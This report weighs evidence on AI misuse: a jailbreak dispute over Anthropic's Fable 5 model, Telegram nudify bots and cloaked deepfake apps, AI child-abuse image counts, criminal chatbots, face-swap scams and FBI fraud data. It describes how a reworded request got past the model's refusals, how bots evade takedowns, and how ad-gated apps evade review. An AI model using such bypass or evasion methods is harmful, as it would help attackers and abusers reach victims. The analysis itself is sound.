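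Officials thought this gave access to capabilities that Anthropic had promised to block. Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given no details.

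The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, noted that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, officials had never raised it with the company. This evidence is not enough to count the alleged use as a documented crime.

Moussouris replied that Amazon had found ordinary code repair, "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders ask for such repairs every day, and in her view Anthropic could not block these requests without making the model worse at defence. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same work. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether the government's hostility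 to Anthropic had played a part.

The request was ordinary, as the critics said, but it could still help an attacker. Kahn pointed out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are. The better argument against the controls is that an attacker would have gained so little from using Fable in particular. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

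Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", which was too strong, but she was right that a fix would have a drawback, because the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off with Astra, warning in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks might interrupt legitimate security work.

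Much of the disagreement came from Anthropic's decision to make Fable refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through. Amazon's rewording got past one of those refusals. This was a jailbreak if the term means any prompt that makes a model break its own rules, even though the rule covered work that defenders do all the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that such a finding was no reason to recall a model.

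The industry had no agreed way to settle how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score each jailbreak on four points:

1. how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
4. how easily other people could find it

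Amazon's technique would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work, and high on the fourth because the dispute put it in the news.

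## Did deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud grow as reported?

People can use AI tools to make sexual deepfakes and run scams without attacking an LLM system, so these harms don't show whether the warnings about prompt injection were right. They are relevant to a different part of the reporting, which described misuse that was already happening and tried to measure its extent. The misuse was real, but the figures need to be treated with more caution.

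### Counting bots on Telegram

A "nudify" bot on Telegram is a program that returns a fake nude when a user sends it a photo of a clothed person. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, uncovered one of the first in 2020. ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women* describes an early bot that worked only on pictures of women and had a channel with about 25,000 members.

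Wired published "Millions of People Are Using Abusive AI 'Nudify' Bots on Telegram" on 15 October 2024, according to the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes*, which credits the magazine but names no writer. Deccan Herald's *Seven years on, the explicit deepfake business is still thriving on Telegram* reports Wired's count second-hand. Wired looked through Telegram communities that shared explicit deepfakes, found at least 50 bots, and added up the "monthly users" each displayed, for a total of more than 4 million. Two bots listed over 400,000 each and another 14 over 100,000 each, so these 16 made up roughly half the total or more. Wired also found 25 supporting channels with over 3 million members combined.

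Four million monthly users doesn't mean 4 million people, because someone who tried three bots in a month would count three times. Free credits for newcomers encourage people to try several. The figure also doesn't show how many images were made, since one user might make hundreds and another none, or how many women were in the photos. But Wired looked only at bots in English, so it probably missed much of the market.

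Telegram removed 75 bots and channels after Wired asked about them, according to Candid.Technology. Wired had found the same number (50 bots and 25 channels). Replacements soon appeared.

Wired later counted 1.4 million accounts signed up to 39 deepfake bots and channels, a figure quoted by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. This is about two-thirds lower than the earlier 4 million, but the totals aren't comparable. The earlier figure covered monthly users of bots alone, while the later one counted sign-ups to both bots and channels, including people who may no longer open them. Telegram had also removed the bots and channels from the first investigation, so the second count must mostly cover new ones, and neither count was exhaustive. In September 2026 the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar identified 36 bots that could make nude images or videos of real people, as Martinsen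 (2026) reported in *Advarer mod nøgenbilleder på Telegram*, but that number doesn't establish a trend either.

### Why the bots come back

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, spent two weeks in June 2026 studying how these bots survive removal. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, Jarvis compares the bot to a storefront. It shows the menu, takes the photo and delivers the result. The code, payment system and image generator often run elsewhere, so when Telegram deletes the bot, the operator loses the cheapest part of the business.

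Some bots had serial numbers in their names, such as 34, 35 and 36, which suggests how many earlier ones Telegram had removed. Operators also gave users a permanent website in case the bot disappeared, and some of these sites pointed to its replacement. Many of the websites were blocked in the UK, but their bots still worked there. A virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, got round the block in every case CIR tested.

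Users help to rebuild the audience because many bots give them credits for recruiting others. Some operators may have no image generator of their own and pass requests to a larger service, though Jarvis treats this as plausible rather than proven for every bot. He recommends targeting what is harder to replace, such as payment accounts, web domains and posts that advertise several bots at once.

CIR did not upload photos or generate images, so its study shows how the businesses are organised but not how well each bot works. Many of the links it found were already dead.

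The trade has also spread well beyond Telegram. In November 2026 Wired reported on more than 400 connected apps and web domains that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and, in one case, a tool for turning pet photos into portraits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). Once downloaded, each app sent a server information about how the user had reached it, which determined the version shown. Users who had clicked one of the network's Facebook or Instagram adverts could get the deepfake tools, while others saw the innocent version.

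Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics found 27 of these apps on Google's Play Store in September, with more than 350,000 total downloads. Some of those downloads may have been for harmless uses, such as making pet portraits. Apple removed 19 apps and said the developers had swapped in pornographic content after its reviewers approved the apps. A count of Telegram bots would miss this whole network, which is another reason not to read the lower Telegram figure as a decline.

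### Images and victims

Counts of abuse images measure the harm more directly than counts of users. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, found 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The headline figure of 40 percent understates the change because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly average nearly tripled. Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender.

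Some of that rise could come from analysts searching harder or getting more tips. But the totals leave out video, which the IWF says is growing noticeably, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian. A service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down had already received 420 reports in 2026 of pictures the children believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports come from the victims, so they don't depend on how hard the IWF searches.

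Sexual deepfakes had confirmed victims before Wired counted the bots. In 2023, children in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake sexual images of more than 20 schoolgirls from the girls' social media photos. A youth court later convicted 15 minors. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes shared on Telegram affected more than 500 schools and universities, and most of those arrested were teenagers. Jarvis also describes an attempt in late 2025 to extort money from a British secondary school with AI-generated abuse images of its pupils.

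This evidence supports the warning that sexual deepfakes were spreading and easy to make, but it doesn't show the total number of victims, many of whom may never learn that an image of them exists.

### New bans, old websites

On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to* (Stanciuc, 2026), the ban covers selling or using such a system, and providers of general image tools must build in safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

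The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that the Commission had asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop these apps from reaching users. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still online in the EU that afternoon. The ten had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but it does show that the operators of those nine sites had not left the EU in advance.

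Action elsewhere has been piecemeal. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). In September, a judge ruled against Elon Musk's xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's law on nudify tools, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. In *nudification*, Masnick supports stopping this abuse but thinks the Minnesota law is too broad because it doesn't require the image to be non-consensual.

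Banning apps also leaves the underlying models available, so if a regulator shuts down one app, someone else can build another on the same model. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and run small public programs built on them, prohibits non-consensual sexual images. But AI Forensics found that only 3 percent of the programs it audited there checked their own output, according to The Next Web.

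### Chatbots sold to criminals

Burgess's August 2023 article on fraud covered WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that sellers advertised to criminals as having no safety rules. In ads on criminal forums, FraudGPT's anonymous seller claimed that the chatbot could write undetectable malware and find security holes, and that it had more than 3,000 sales and reviews. Outsiders could not check the sales.

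The evidence for WormGPT was better but narrow. Daniel Kelley, a researcher working with the security company SlashNext, asked it for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a false invoice, and it wrote a persuasive one. His test showed that WormGPT could help with a common kind of fraud, but not that it could write working malware or that its emails earned criminals more than ones they wrote themselves. Mainstream chatbots could also write phishing emails once a user had jailbroken them.

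The article said the chatbots might be a scam on the criminals who bought them. It therefore claimed only that criminals wanted such tools and sellers were offering them, which was true whether or not FraudGPT did what its seller promised.

### A live face on the call

In April 2024 Burgess reported that romance scammers had begun to change their faces during live video calls. Video calls had been a good way to check whether an online admirer was real. The scammers belonged to the "Yahoo Boys", a loose network based largely in Nigeria, and used face-swapping software that anyone could get. Recordings they had posted online showed the method working. But scammers have reason to post the calls that went well, and a handful of recordings can't show how often the method worked or how much money it brought in.

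By 2026 there were signs that the business had grown. In March of that year, Wired reported that scam compounds in Southeast Asia were recruiting "AI models" to talk to victims on video. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* says that live face-swapping is now good enough for such calls and that the scale is new, with one person handling dozens or even hundreds of calls a day. In another account of the investigation, Aiello reports that dozens of recruitment channels appeared on Telegram within a year. The 2024 article was right about the direction of the trend, although job adverts are evidence of demand and don't show how many victims paid.

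The job title is also misleading, because a person can do the work without AI. Aiello writes that deepfake software usually makes the models look like someone else. But Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* recounts how the blogger recognised a woman in one of these channels whom scammers had used two months earlier when they tried to scam his mother, so they had presumably been using her own face. He describes the job as being the attractive face behind the scam, on calls and in photos.

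Models are also available to scammers who work alone. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes a monthly subscription that offers video and voice recordings by Asian and European women. (In "pig butchering", the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before taking their money, often through a fake investment.) An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought LLMs might eventually take over the later stages of these scams as well, but for now the gangs are still hiring people.

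### How much fraud involves AI?

The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to treat AI separately. According to PPC Land, the report linked AI to 22,364 of about 1 million complaints and $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses, or about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses.

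The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. The gap may reflect the type of fraud rather than the use of AI, since $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses came from investment scams, in which victims often lose large sums anyway. AI-related cases made up only about 7 percent of the $8.6 billion in total investment scam losses reported in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

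Romance scams cost victims $929 million in 2025, according to the FBI. That figure is close to the AI total but covers every romance scam, with or without a deepfake. A romance scam that ends in a fake investment might also be recorded as investment fraud, so the category doesn't reliably measure the scams described in the April 2024 article.

The larger difficulty is how the FBI decides that a case involves AI. It relies on what victims write and the keywords they use, according to a statement it gave The Register, quoted by Shadow AI Watch, and it accepts that the true number could be higher. Victims have no way of knowing that an LLM wrote the messages, and they won't notice a good face-swap. The FBI could also overcount, because someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the scammer never used it.

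Even a perfect count of AI-assisted scams wouldn't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI. The first year of figures also can't show growth. The FBI's numbers for 2026 will allow a first comparison, but a rise could be partly due to more victims having learned to suspect AI.
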